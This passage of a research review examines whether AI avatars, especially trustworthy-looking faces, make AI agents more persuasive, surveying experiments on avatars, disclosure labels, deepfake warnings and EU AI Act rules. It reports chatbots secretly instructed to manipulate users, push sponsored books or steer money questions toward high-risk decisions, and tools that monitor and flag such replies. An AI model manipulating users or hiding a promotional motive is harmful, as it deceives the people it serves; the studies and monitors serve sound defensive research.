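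A talking face could even reduce the agent's influence, because speech is slow. At 150 words a minute, the AI would need about two minutes to say one of its 294-word replies, and few customers would sit through it. An avatar that spoke in shorter turns would make fewer claims. In the competition with debaters, the AI lost 4.2 points because of the limits on length and speed. An operator could avoid some of this loss by showing text next to the avatar.

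### Four avatars against a text chatbot

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is the closest test of what an avatar adds to an AI conversation. The study randomly assigned 576 American adults to six groups. Four groups talked aloud with an avatar about sustainable shopping for at least five minutes. The avatar was a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actress Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. The fifth group typed messages to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. All five agents had the same facts about packaging. The images were stylised, partly to avoid the uncanny valley.

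Before and after the conversation, participants chose one product from each of four pairs (snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit), without buying anything. The two products in a pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. The table shows how many more low-packaging products people chose the second time, how each group compared with the group that had no conversation (after adjusting for starting scores and personal characteristics), and how trustworthy people rated the agent from 1 to 7.

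| Group | Average increase (out of 4) | Difference from no conversation | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | +0.49 | 5.25 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | +0.61 | 4.71 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | +0.48 | 4.99 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | +0.40 | 4.62 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 | 4.57 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – | – |

People who had no conversation also chose more low-packaging products the second time, perhaps because the questions in between had drawn their attention to the environment. All four avatars led to a larger increase than this, but the text chatbot did not.

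The unnamed woman is the fairest comparison with text, because she and the chatbot had closely matched instructions and neither played a famous character. On average, people who talked with her made 0.40 more sustainable choices than people who used the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67), or about one extra sustainable choice in every ten.

Her face may not have caused this difference. She and her users also spoke aloud, while the chatbot and its users typed. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn say their experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. For example, saying aloud that you will buy refills might feel like more of a commitment than typing it, in which case a voice assistant with no face would have had the same effect.

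The chatbot was also a weak comparison. It had no effect, although text conversations change people's minds in other research. One likely reason is that all the agents had instructions to compare refills with bottles once, when relevant, and otherwise to give figures only on request. They could not present the user with a large number of claims, which is what makes text so effective at changing attitudes. The experiment shows that avatars were more persuasive than a restrained chatbot, but an avatar might add much less to an agent that already argues well.

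The avatars' advantage was also limited to the shopping task. The six groups did not differ significantly in the share of a bonus they pledged to a climate cause, or in their willingness to share information about the climate. The text AI that competed with fundraisers used a strategy designed to raise donations, and increased them by 21 percentage points. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a text agent with an effective fundraising strategy may well raise more than an agent with a face and no such strategy.

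### Whether the avatars worked by seeming trustworthy

In this experiment, the agents that people trusted more did not change their choices more. This counts against the idea that a face persuades by making an agent look trustworthy. People trusted the unnamed woman only slightly more than the text chatbot (4.62 against 4.57), but only she influenced their choices. The likeness of Greta Thunberg had the largest effect, though its trust rating was middling.

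Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn tested this more formally with a credibility score that combined trustworthiness, expertise and attractiveness. They estimated how much of each avatar's advantage over text was associated with higher credibility. The estimate was about a quarter for the whale and not distinguishable from zero for the other three avatars.

Even the result for the whale is hard to interpret. Participants rated the agents after making their choices, so some may have found the whale credible because it had already persuaded them. They may also have meant something different by "trustworthy" when rating a whale than when rating a woman.

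The four avatars, one of which was a whale, did not differ significantly in their effect on shopping choices, so the advantage over text evidently did not depend on a human face. But each group had fewer than 101 people, and the researchers calculated that a comparison of two groups had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if Cohen's d was about 0.41 or more. A smaller difference between faces could still be worth a lot of money to a bank with millions of customers.

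The characters also said different things. The whale described changes to its Arctic home in the first person, and 22 of the 97 people who talked with it later mentioned affected animals or ecosystems in their comments, compared with only one person in the other groups. The whale was the only agent that significantly improved general environmental attitudes compared with no conversation, which may be due more to its story than to its looks.

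About two months later, 287 of the participants repeated the shopping task. Only the whale's group still made significantly more sustainable choices than the group without a conversation, with a difference of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.10). The estimate for the unnamed woman was 0.26 (−0.24 to 0.76), so her effect may have lasted or disappeared.

The whale's lead over the average of the other avatars was not quite statistically significant. The follow-up also does not measure how long the effect of a single conversation lasts, because participants could have had another session with the same agent before then. The average score among returning members of the whale's group rose from 2.86 at the end of the first session to 3.24 at the follow-up, which a fading memory of one conversation would not explain.

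Persuasion by text fades considerably without further contact. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their policy debates again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Nobody has shown that a human-looking face makes such effects last longer.

### Voices without faces

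Several experiments show that an AI with a voice but no face can change people's minds. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 British adults either talked aloud about feminism with an AI that had no face or, in a control group, recorded their own views. When the researchers told the AI to maintain that feminism had gone too far, or not far enough, participants' opinions moved towards that position, even though the AI had not been told to persuade anyone.

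Frantzi and colleagues had no text group and describe the evidence comparing voice with text as sparse. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested both voice and text. Compared with a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, the AI persuaded both the group that spoke with it (24 people) and the group that typed (32 people). These groups are too small to show which medium worked better, and people in the audio group could also read a transcript.

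*Future You* (2025) tested an AI that plays an older version of the user through text, voice or an avatar. According to Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, the three versions had similar main effects. They also cite a virtual reality study in which giving an agent a body made it feel more present but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. These results make it less likely that avatars have a general advantage over text, though the conversations had different aims.

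People did talk about different things with the text, voice and avatar versions of their future self. Careers, business and advice made up 52.6% of the text conversations, 31.1% of the avatar conversations and 26.0% of the voice conversations. The avatar's share was much closer to the voice version's, which suggests that speech may have changed the topics more than the face did.

Differences in what people disclose complicate any comparison between a chatbot and an avatar. Customers may tell the avatar more about their families and the chatbot more about their finances. Even if both run on the same language model with identical instructions, the model will then have different information to use, and its arguments will differ.

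### Video, pictures and smiles

Older research on political messages tests the effect of seeing a speaker more cleanly, because the words can stay the same. In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared videos with their transcripts in two experiments with 7,609 Americans. According to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, participants watched a clip, read its transcript or received no message. One experiment used 48 political advertisements, and the other used 24 popular YouTube videos about Covid-19.

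People were modestly more likely to believe that events had really happened when they saw them on video than when they read about them. Video's advantage over text was only a third as large for changes in attitudes and behaviour. So video can increase a message's credibility more than its persuasiveness.

Watching a clip was more persuasive than reading its transcript, by about as much as reading the transcript was more persuasive than receiving no message. Video could therefore have roughly doubled the effect of text and still have persuaded few people, because the transcript had so little effect.

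How much a face would help an AI agent persuade depends on whether it adds a fixed amount to the effect of the words or multiplies that effect. Suppose a transcript moves opinions by 1 point and a video by 2. If video adds a fixed amount, a conversation that moves opinions by 14 points in text would move them by 15 with a face. If video doubles the effect, the same conversation would move them by 28. Comparing videos with transcripts can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also doesn't isolate the effect of a face, because the clips contained music, editing and scenes without a speaker.

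There is some evidence that visual material can fail to make a chatbot more persuasive, or even make it less so. In *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 344 people chatted for three minutes with an AI that collected donations for an invented wildlife charity. Before the conversation, they saw either a happy picture of a polar bear with her cubs, a distressing one or no picture. People who saw no picture donated the most from an imaginary €10 and felt the most empathy for the cause.

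The pictures showed the animals, not the agent, so the result provides little evidence about faces. More relevantly, Genç and colleagues also made the chatbot either optimistic or pessimistic. People trusted the optimistic one more, found it more competent and felt closer to it, but they did not give it more money. An avatar that looks pleasant could likewise gain trust without getting people to give more.

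A familiar human face can also lose some of its influence when it appears on an avatar. In *The detachment of responsibility* (Wang, Wu and Ni, 2026), 211 Chinese participants received a message about pancreatic cancer screening from a doctor or blogger, or from that person's digital avatar. Those who heard the avatar were less willing to follow the advice, apparently because they held it less responsible for what it said. This difference in perceived responsibility was larger when the avatar represented a doctor.

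Sartore and Signori found no such drop in willingness, but neither experiment included a group that read the message as text. That comparison matters to a company replacing its chatbot with an avatar, because an avatar could be less persuasive than the human original and still be more persuasive than a written message.

Adding a smile is one of the easiest changes a designer can make to an avatar, but it had no detectable effect in *Smiling and first impressions in ad hoc entrustment decisions* (Bauermann, Schindler and colleagues, 2026). 268 medical students read descriptions of clinical tasks, such as taking a blood sample, watched five-second clips of avatars representing fellow students, and decided whether to entrust each one with the task. Every avatar appeared once with a neutral expression and once with a Duchenne smile, which also involves the muscles around the eyes.

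Across the students' 19,296 decisions, smiling multiplied the odds that an avatar would get the task by 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.07. The typical student gave the task to about 56% of the avatars, and from that baseline the interval rules out a gain of more than about 2 percentage points. Smiling did not raise trust ratings either.

Clip length may be part of the reason, since a smile no longer helped after five seconds in Ueda and Yoshikawa's experiment. The students also had a description of the task to think about, and Bauermann and colleagues suggest that this context outweighed the smile.

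Students were more likely to entrust a task to avatars they rated as trustworthy (correlation 0.55). But the smile changed neither the ratings nor the decisions, so a designer cannot conclude from the correlation that a better face would bring in more business, or work out how to make an avatar more persuasive. The avatars had simple, silent heads, and the experiment did not compare face shapes designed to look more or less trustworthy.

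### The missing experiment

None of the existing studies isolates the effect of a trustworthy-looking face in conversation. Trust-game studies vary the shape of the face but include no conversation. The experiment with the whale included a conversation but changed the voice, the character and the medium along with the face. Yang, Guo and Mousas kept their agents' knowledge constant but changed the face and voice together. An experiment to isolate the effect would keep the language model, instructions and voice the same and change only how trustworthy the face looks.

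*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes browser software that adds an avatar to a commercial voice AI and moves the avatar in time with the AI's audio. Researchers can switch avatars at random without altering the voice or the way the service generates its replies. The software worked with two services.

Researchers could start with about 20 generated faces and make two versions of each by moving it along the trait direction for trustworthiness. With only one face, the results might reflect a quirk of that face. They would need to keep apparent age, attractiveness and realism as constant as possible, and have new raters confirm that the two versions differ in trustworthiness. A gap of about two standard deviations would be similar to the difference between an average generated face and the most trustworthy-looking one in a large batch. The gap of six standard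 deviations in the trust games of Rezlescu and colleagues would exaggerate what an operator could gain.

Adding a group that hears the same voice with no face, and another that uses text, would make the result easier to interpret. If both faces persuade people more than the voice alone does, and by the same amount, then having a face matters but choosing a trustworthy one does not. If only the trustworthy face persuades people more than the voice alone, then the operator's choice of face matters.

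Live conversations will still differ, because the model responds to what people say. Someone who likes the agent's face may reveal more about their savings, which the model can then use to persuade them. This extra disclosure is part of the face's effect, so researchers should compare everyone assigned to one face with everyone assigned to the other. Adjusting for what people said would hide some of that effect. A second version of the experiment with fixed replies could show whether the face also changes how people respond to identical words.

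The outcome should be a decision in which people have something to lose. For example, researchers could give each participant £10 to put into one of two investments with different fees, and let them later collect what was left. The agent would recommend the investment with lower fees to half of the participants and the one with higher fees to the rest. This would test whether a trustworthy face makes people more likely to accept advice that is bad for them. Researchers could then repay anyone who lost money by following the advice.

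Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose 20% of people accept the bad advice with the less trustworthy face and 23% with the more trustworthy one. By the standard formula, the experiment would need about 2,900 people per face for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it found no difference with that many people, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2 percentage points either side of zero. Testing whether the face helps bad advice 3 points more than it helps good advice would take roughly four times as many people as testing for an overall difference of 3 points.

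Hackenburg and colleagues analysed almost 19,000 text conversations, so academic researchers can work on this scale. A bank could do so more easily with its own customers, but it would have little reason to publish the results.

### Who starts the conversation

A face may have its greatest influence before the agent says anything, by affecting who chooses to talk to it. Most experiments on AI persuasion cannot detect this effect because they pay people to take part. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, for example, required participants to spend at least five minutes with their agent, whereas a bank's customers can close the chat window after a second.

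Researchers who study text persuasion think the difficulty of getting people to engage seriously limits its power. In the petition experiments, the best of eight strategies beat the worst by only 7.5 percentage points, and Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI may be engagement rather than technique. David Rand, who worked on the comparison of videos and transcripts, told MIT News that someone scrolling through a news feed may be more likely to stop for a video than for text, so video can reach more people even if it is hardly more persuasive.

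The experiments with photographs are a better guide to whether someone starts a conversation with an AI agent than to what happens over ten minutes of talking. A customer who sees an avatar next to a button marked "Ask me about your savings" has little to judge besides the face. An impression that forms in a tenth of a second could affect whether the customer presses the button, even if the agent's answers later replace it. A smile that loses its appeal within five seconds may still influence that choice.

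Suppose a million customers see the button, 5% of them start a conversation, and the conversation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to buy a fund. The bank gains 5,000 buyers. If a more appealing face raises the share who start a conversation to 6%, the bank gains 6,000, although the agent is no more persuasive. To gain the same 1,000 extra buyers from the original 5%, the face would have to raise the effect of each conversation from 10 points to 12.

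The extra customers may be harder to persuade than the first ones. In the petition experiments, AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. If the face attracts people with little interest in investing and the conversation raises the share who buy by only 5 percentage points, the bank gains 500 buyers instead of 1,000. The bank may also lose conversations with customers who would rather type than talk to an avatar.

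A face could also make people more likely to return. Because the effects of text persuasion fade over months, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that how much they matter in practice may depend on how often people talk with AI. An avatar that customers enjoy seeing every month could sell more over a year than one that is slightly more convincing in a single conversation. Nobody seems to have tested this with faces that differ only in trustworthiness.

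An operator or a researcher could measure the effect on engagement separately by showing visitors one of two faces, or none, on the button that starts the conversation, and then holding every conversation in text. The face could still influence who starts a conversation and what they expect, but visitors would not see it while the agent argued. The comparison would have to include visitors who never press the button. Otherwise, a face that attracted many hesitant customers could seem to make the agent less persuasive even though it increased total sales.

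## What AI disclosure does to trust and persuasion

Telling people that a face or speaker is artificial can lower their opinion of it, but in most experiments this has hardly made the speaker less persuasive. Warnings that point out a specific manipulation attempt as it happens have worked better. Nearly all of this research used still pictures or text, so it tests only parts of what an agent with an avatar does.

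A disclosure can contain at least three different messages, each relevant to a different step between a face and a decision.

| Message | How a customer could use it | Step it could interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| This image is generated | Stop reading character into the features | From the face to an impression |
| This speaker is an AI | Give less weight to how warm or expert the speaker seems | From the impression to a decision |
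| This speaker is paid to persuade you | Check the advice and allow for bias | Failing to correct for the influence |

Citi presents Citi Sky as an AI, so clients already know they are not talking to a person. A label would be more informative on a video call where customers could mistake an avatar for an employee. Even a customer who receives all three messages has to guess how much to correct.

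In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, avatars changed people's choices in a simulated shop. The researchers recommend that companies disclose who sponsors an agent, what it is trying to achieve and that its human likeness is synthetic. They also recommend that companies get consent for personalised persuasion and make it easy to decline. They did not test whether such disclosures would have weakened the avatars' effect.

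### Labels on faces

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, tested whether a label changes how people process a face or only what they report about it afterwards. Thirty participants looked at 240 faces for four seconds each. Half were photographs of real people, and half were generated with Stable Diffusion. Each face had a "Made with AI" label, a "Made by a human" label or no label, and half of the labels were false. Electrodes recorded the participants' brain activity while a camera tracked their gaze.

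Faces with a label produced a slightly larger brain response that peaked about a quarter of a second after the face appeared. This response grows when people notice something unexpected. A later response, linked to revising an interpretation, was slightly larger when the label was false. Both differences are tentative because they were under 0.2 microvolts and their 95% intervals included zero. The last response, between 400 and 800 milliseconds, reflects emotional engagement and did not differ between conditions.

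The effects on gaze were clearer. When a generated face had a label, participants' eyes paused about 4% more often and each pause was about 5% shorter, so total viewing time hardly changed. Participants may have been looking back at the face to check it against the label.

The generated faces were easier to recognise as artificial than a good avatar would be. In a preliminary study, 169 people rated 320 generated faces, and the researchers selected the 82 that people reliably identified as artificial. Participants could therefore often tell that the label "Made by a human" was wrong, which they would not be able to do with a more convincing face.

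This experiment did not measure persuasion. Participants judged only whether each image was AI-generated and how confident they were. We can't tell from a larger brain response whether a viewer trusts the face more or less. A label might still protect people who show no emotional response, because a customer can calmly decide to ignore a salesperson.

Labelling faces as AI-generated may affect responses to smiling faces more than to angry ones. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues, who showed people real photographs and described some as AI-generated. When people believed a smiling face was AI-generated, much of the brain's usual emotional response to it disappeared, but the response to angry faces did not change. An operator that relies on an avatar's warm smile might therefore lose some of the smile's benefit by labelling the avatar.

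Long and colleagues measured trust directly in their comparison of AI headshots with professional photographs. They randomly assigned each picture a caption saying either that an AI tool had generated it from real photos of the person or that a photography company had taken it, so some captions were false. The AI caption lowered ratings of the picture's quality by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. It lowered ratings of the person's trustworthiness by 0.05 points on a nine-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval rules out a loss of more than about 0.27 points.

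This average combines opposite reactions. People who said they knew little about AI rated both the picture and the person lower when the caption mentioned AI. People who said they knew a lot rated AI pictures, and the people in them, higher with the AI caption. Long and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they asked about AI knowledge only after participants had rated the pictures. Viewers also read in the caption that there was a real person behind the image. An avatar's face may not belong to anyone, which gives a customer a better reason to disregard it.

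Earlier research did find that a label can reduce trust. In *Are natural faces merely labelled as artificial trusted less?*, Liefooghe, Oliveira and Leisten (2023) told participants that some photographs of real faces were artificial, and participants trusted those faces less. But the effect disappeared when each participant saw only faces labelled artificial or only faces labelled natural. This could explain why Long and colleagues found no effect on trust, since each of their participants saw the same type of caption on every picture.

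Jakesch and colleagues found a similar pattern with written Airbnb profiles, according to Mitrevska and colleagues. Telling people that AI had written a profile reduced trust only when they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Labeling an avatar as AI should therefore reduce trust in it more when a bank shows the avatar next to human advisers than when the avatar is the only adviser in the app.

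### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people discount an argument when they know AI wrote it. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies that were not widely debated, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

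The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of it. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief does not explain why the label made so little difference. Older participants responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. This difference may be due to chance, because age was one of five characteristics the researchers examined, but it could matter for an avatar that advises people on their pensions.

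People have more opportunity to react to a speaker in a conversation than in a single message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a text chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The chatbot told some participants it was human and others it was an AI. Across both groups, it raised support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, compared with an unrelated video.

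Claiming to be human made a difference of 0.00 points immediately and 0.018 points five weeks later. The standard error of the immediate result rules out a benefit of more than about 0.07 points, again less than a fifth of the chatbot's total effect. The comparison depends on participants believing the claim, because anyone who didn't believe it was in effect talking to a disclosed AI.

Other experiments seem to contradict these results, but they asked people what they thought of a message, whereas Gallegos and Chen measured how far people's views moved. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes two of these experiments. In one, people preferred vaccine messages from human authorities to messages labelled as AI-written. In the other, they judged arguments less persuasive with an AI label. Chen and colleagues point out that judgments of how persuasive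 a message is rarely correlate with how well it persuades.

Disclosure may have more effect on whether people talk to the agent at all. Long and colleagues cite research by Luo and colleagues on customer service chatbots as evidence that telling people they are dealing with a machine can reduce engagement or purchases even when the conversation's content stays the same. Experiments that pay people to hold a conversation would largely miss this effect.

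Disclosure can also damage the operator's reputation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom a description of planned outreach from a political campaign. They varied whether a person or an AI chatbot would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. People found AI outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom, and trusted the organisation behind it less. An open intention to persuade had similar effects. But AI involvement did not reliably reduce people's willingness to take part in either country. Participants were reacting to a description, and might react differently to an actual conversation.

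### Telling people that the speaker is selling something

Customers have more reason to doubt advice if they know the adviser is promoting a product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who chose a book to receive after the experiment. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

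Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot without a face. Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of correct guesses, counting zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
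| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reported standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 13-point reduction to a 1-point increase. Disclosure may therefore have helped a little, but most of the chatbot's influence remained.

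However, participants had little reason to resist. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the books were on average as good as the others, and a disappointing book does a reader little harm. A label on a fund with high fees might make customers more careful.

The chatbot lost more influence when it hid its promotional motive than when the motive was disclosed, perhaps because a chatbot trying to avoid notice cannot recommend a product as forcefully. An operator could therefore sell more by disclosing the promotion than by having its agent conceal it. This means honest companies lose little by disclosing, but it also suggests that disclosure does little to protect their customers.

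### Rating a source lower and still following it

In the experiment by Sartore and Signori at the University of Verona, women were about as willing to follow an openly artificial avatar as a human professional, although they trusted it less. They also judged its message slightly less accurate (5.25 against 5.64 out of 7).

Sartore and Signori conclude that health organisations can disclose an avatar without losing compliance, but they cannot show this because no group saw the same avatar without the disclosure. They suggest that Wang and colleagues found lower compliance with AI avatars because earlier experiments concealed the AI or only hinted at it, whereas full disclosure lets people acknowledge it and move on. They did not test this explanation by comparing full disclosure with concealment or hints. Their results on eeriness are also hard to interpret, since they describe the avatar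 as eerier in the text but report a higher average score for the human in the table.

The gap between trust and compliance is plausible, and it also appears in other research. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people rated a source as less competent after learning it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

People can judge advice separately from the person or machine that gives it. A woman who already knows she is due for a mammogram does not need to trust the speaker much to book one. In the Verona experiment, the topic affected willingness to act far more than the source did, with averages of 5.50 for mammograms and 4.11 for psychotherapy.

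People may also trust an agent less after disclosure and still follow its advice. Suppose a customer follows advice from any source whose trustworthiness they rate at least 4 out of 7. They would still follow the advice if disclosure lowered their rating from 5.7 to 5.1, but the same drop from 4.3 would make them refuse. Disclosure would then have the most effect on agents that people barely trusted to begin with, and an operator could offset that effect by giving its agent a more trustworthy-looking face.

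Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people, can influence viewers even after a warning that they are fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in two countries in which fake videos harmed politicians' reputations even though viewers found them far less believable than genuine ones. People may find an avatar's face easier to dismiss than a deepfake, because the face makes no claim about a real person that they might suspect is partly true.

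### Effects on faces and speakers without a label

Labelling some faces changes how people see the unlabelled ones. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make items without warnings more credible. The effect persists even when people receive an explanation of the labelling policy.

Labelling AI avatars could help dishonest operators, who have the least reason to label their own. Suppose, with invented figures, that of 100 financial advisers who call customers by video, 60 are honest people, 30 are avatars of honest firms and 10 are avatars run by fraudsters. If only the honest firms use labels, the chance that an unlabelled caller is human rises from 60% to 86%, but the chance that the caller is a fraudster also rises, from 10% to 14%. A customer who relaxes because there is no label is making a mistake, even though the caller is more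 likely to be human.

Mitrevska and colleagues suggest labelling human-made images as well, so that people do not have to work out what a missing label means. This works only if fraudsters cannot copy the human label, because viewers who cannot tell a generated face from a real one have no way to check whether the label is true.

A general warning that fakes exist is not a good substitute for disclosure. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports that, without a warning, 32.9% of people who saw a deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of people who saw only genuine videos. In the test with a warning, the researchers asked participants to find the deepfake among five videos, and 21.6% succeeded, according to PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*. That is close to the 20% expected from guessing.

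General warnings can also make people suspicious of everything. Manos Tsakiris, a psychologist whose laboratory studied reactions to generated faces, says in Royal Holloway's *People's trust of fake faces* that people trust any information drastically less once they realise AI images are circulating. He warns that digital education could make people less gullible but also less trusting in general. A bank's customers could then ignore a genuine fraud alert.

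### Warnings during the conversation

A label at the start of a conversation can warn customers to be careful, but it can't alert them when a particular reply is manipulative. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that monitors a chatbot's replies and uses an animated dog to warn the user about tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand.

Researchers tested a tool that warns people when a chatbot is manipulating them. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at set points. Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the tool and 53.7% when it warned them at the moment of manipulation. When the tool also required a written response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other results.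 Briefing people about the tactics beforehand did not significantly help.

The warnings changed behaviour without making people noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged one that contained a manipulative tactic, and the groups did not differ significantly in how aware they felt afterwards. An experiment that measured only awareness would therefore have missed the benefit of the warnings. Measuring only trust can also mislead, because it can exaggerate the benefit of a label.

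*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with more detailed warnings. In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After its third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface marked each manipulative reply for them, and they could open an explanation of the tactic and its hidden motive.

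These warnings reduced the shift in people's beliefs towards the chatbot's goal from 15.3 to 3.3 points out of 100. Trust in the chatbot's good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51 out of 7 (Cohen's d = 0.84). The intention to follow its advice again fell by less (d = 0.52), but both fell substantially, which did not happen in the Verona experiment. Unlike a label stating that the speaker is an AI, a warning that exposes a harmful motive gives people a reason to reject the advice.

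These warnings came from the chatbot's own software. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use, and the interface displayed that plan. A bank is unlikely to show customers its chatbot's plans. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, their AI classifier's labels hardly matched those of human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. The tool by Poonsiriwong and colleagues works from the text, but it had a smaller effect and was tested on far fewer participants.

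Both tools monitor words. Software can mark a manipulative sentence when it appears, but an avatar's trustworthy face is on the screen throughout. A monitor could perhaps detect a smile timed to match a sales pitch. The best time to warn customers about the shape of the face may be just before they accept an offer, when the interface could hide the avatar and show the terms as text.

### Teaching people how AI works

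Training could protect people in conversations that no tool monitors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict words, imitate example answers and choose the responses that earn the highest reward. This shows them how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and personalise its arguments. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

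The 274 participants then talked with an AI that asked for a donation to charity, asked for money without giving a reason, or recommended a hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%. If the AI would otherwise persuade half of the people, the tutorial would lower that to about 37%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 66%.

The tutorial seems to have made people harder to persuade in general, since the success rate fell for the charity as well as for the AI that gave no reason. Among those who paid, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the AI that gave no reason ($43.18 against $60.82). These averages cover only the people whom the AI persuaded, and the tutorial affected who they were, so the differences are not clear evidence of better judgment.

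Training about text may not carry over to faces. In a version for avatars, people could adjust a face's eyebrows and mouth to make it look more trustworthy, then watch the same face give good and bad advice. Researchers could test whether people who had this training were less likely to accept a bad investment recommended by a trustworthy-looking avatar, and whether they still accepted a good one.

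## Legal and design rules that could reduce the risk

Customers rarely know how much a face has influenced them, so their protection depends partly on what operators are allowed to do. The main laws in force in December 2026 require an operator to disclose that its agent, or the agent's face, is artificial, but they put almost no limit on how trustworthy an invented face may look. Design rules could go further, but they would also restrict avatars that do some good, particularly in health and education.

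### What European operators must disclose

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required several kinds of disclosure since 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2026) explains them in non-binding guidelines from July 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* that Commission guidelines still matter considerably in practice.

Companies that supply AI systems for talking with people must design them to tell users, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission lists avatars as an example of such systems, and the rule applies whether or not the face copies a real person. Suppliers can leave out the notice if the user is obviously dealing with an AI, but the Commission accepts this only when there is "almost no doubt", and it treats a human profile picture as a reason for doubt. One prominent notice is usually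 enough, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for financial, insurance, legal and health advice.

The Commission also expects AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting, although Article 50 mentions only disclosing that the system is an AI. Knowing whom an agent acts for would help people most when an unfamiliar agent contacts them. Inside a bank's app, customers already know whose agent they are talking to, and the disclosure would not reveal that the bank earns more from one fund than another.

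The Act separately requires operators to label deep fakes, which it defines as AI-made images, audio or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets this definition to include people who could plausibly exist, so it can cover an invented face, and it specifically mentions realistic AI-generated avatars. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, some in the technology industry had hoped for a narrower interpretation. A court could still adopt a narrower interpretation.

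Cartoon characters are mostly exempt from the label. The Commission gives as one example an advertisement in which AI-generated mice argue about cheese. The talking whale that influenced shoppers about as much as human avatars did would presumably be exempt too, although users would still have to be told that it was an AI. The duty to label therefore depends on an avatar's realism, which is a poor guide to how persuasive it is.

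Operators must also tell people when software infers their emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions. A European bank that copied Citi Sky's reading of client reactions would have to tell clients it was doing so. Data protection law, not Article 50, would require the bank to explain what the readings were for. The Act classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which adds duties such as risk management and human oversight. In 2026 the European Union postponed those duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

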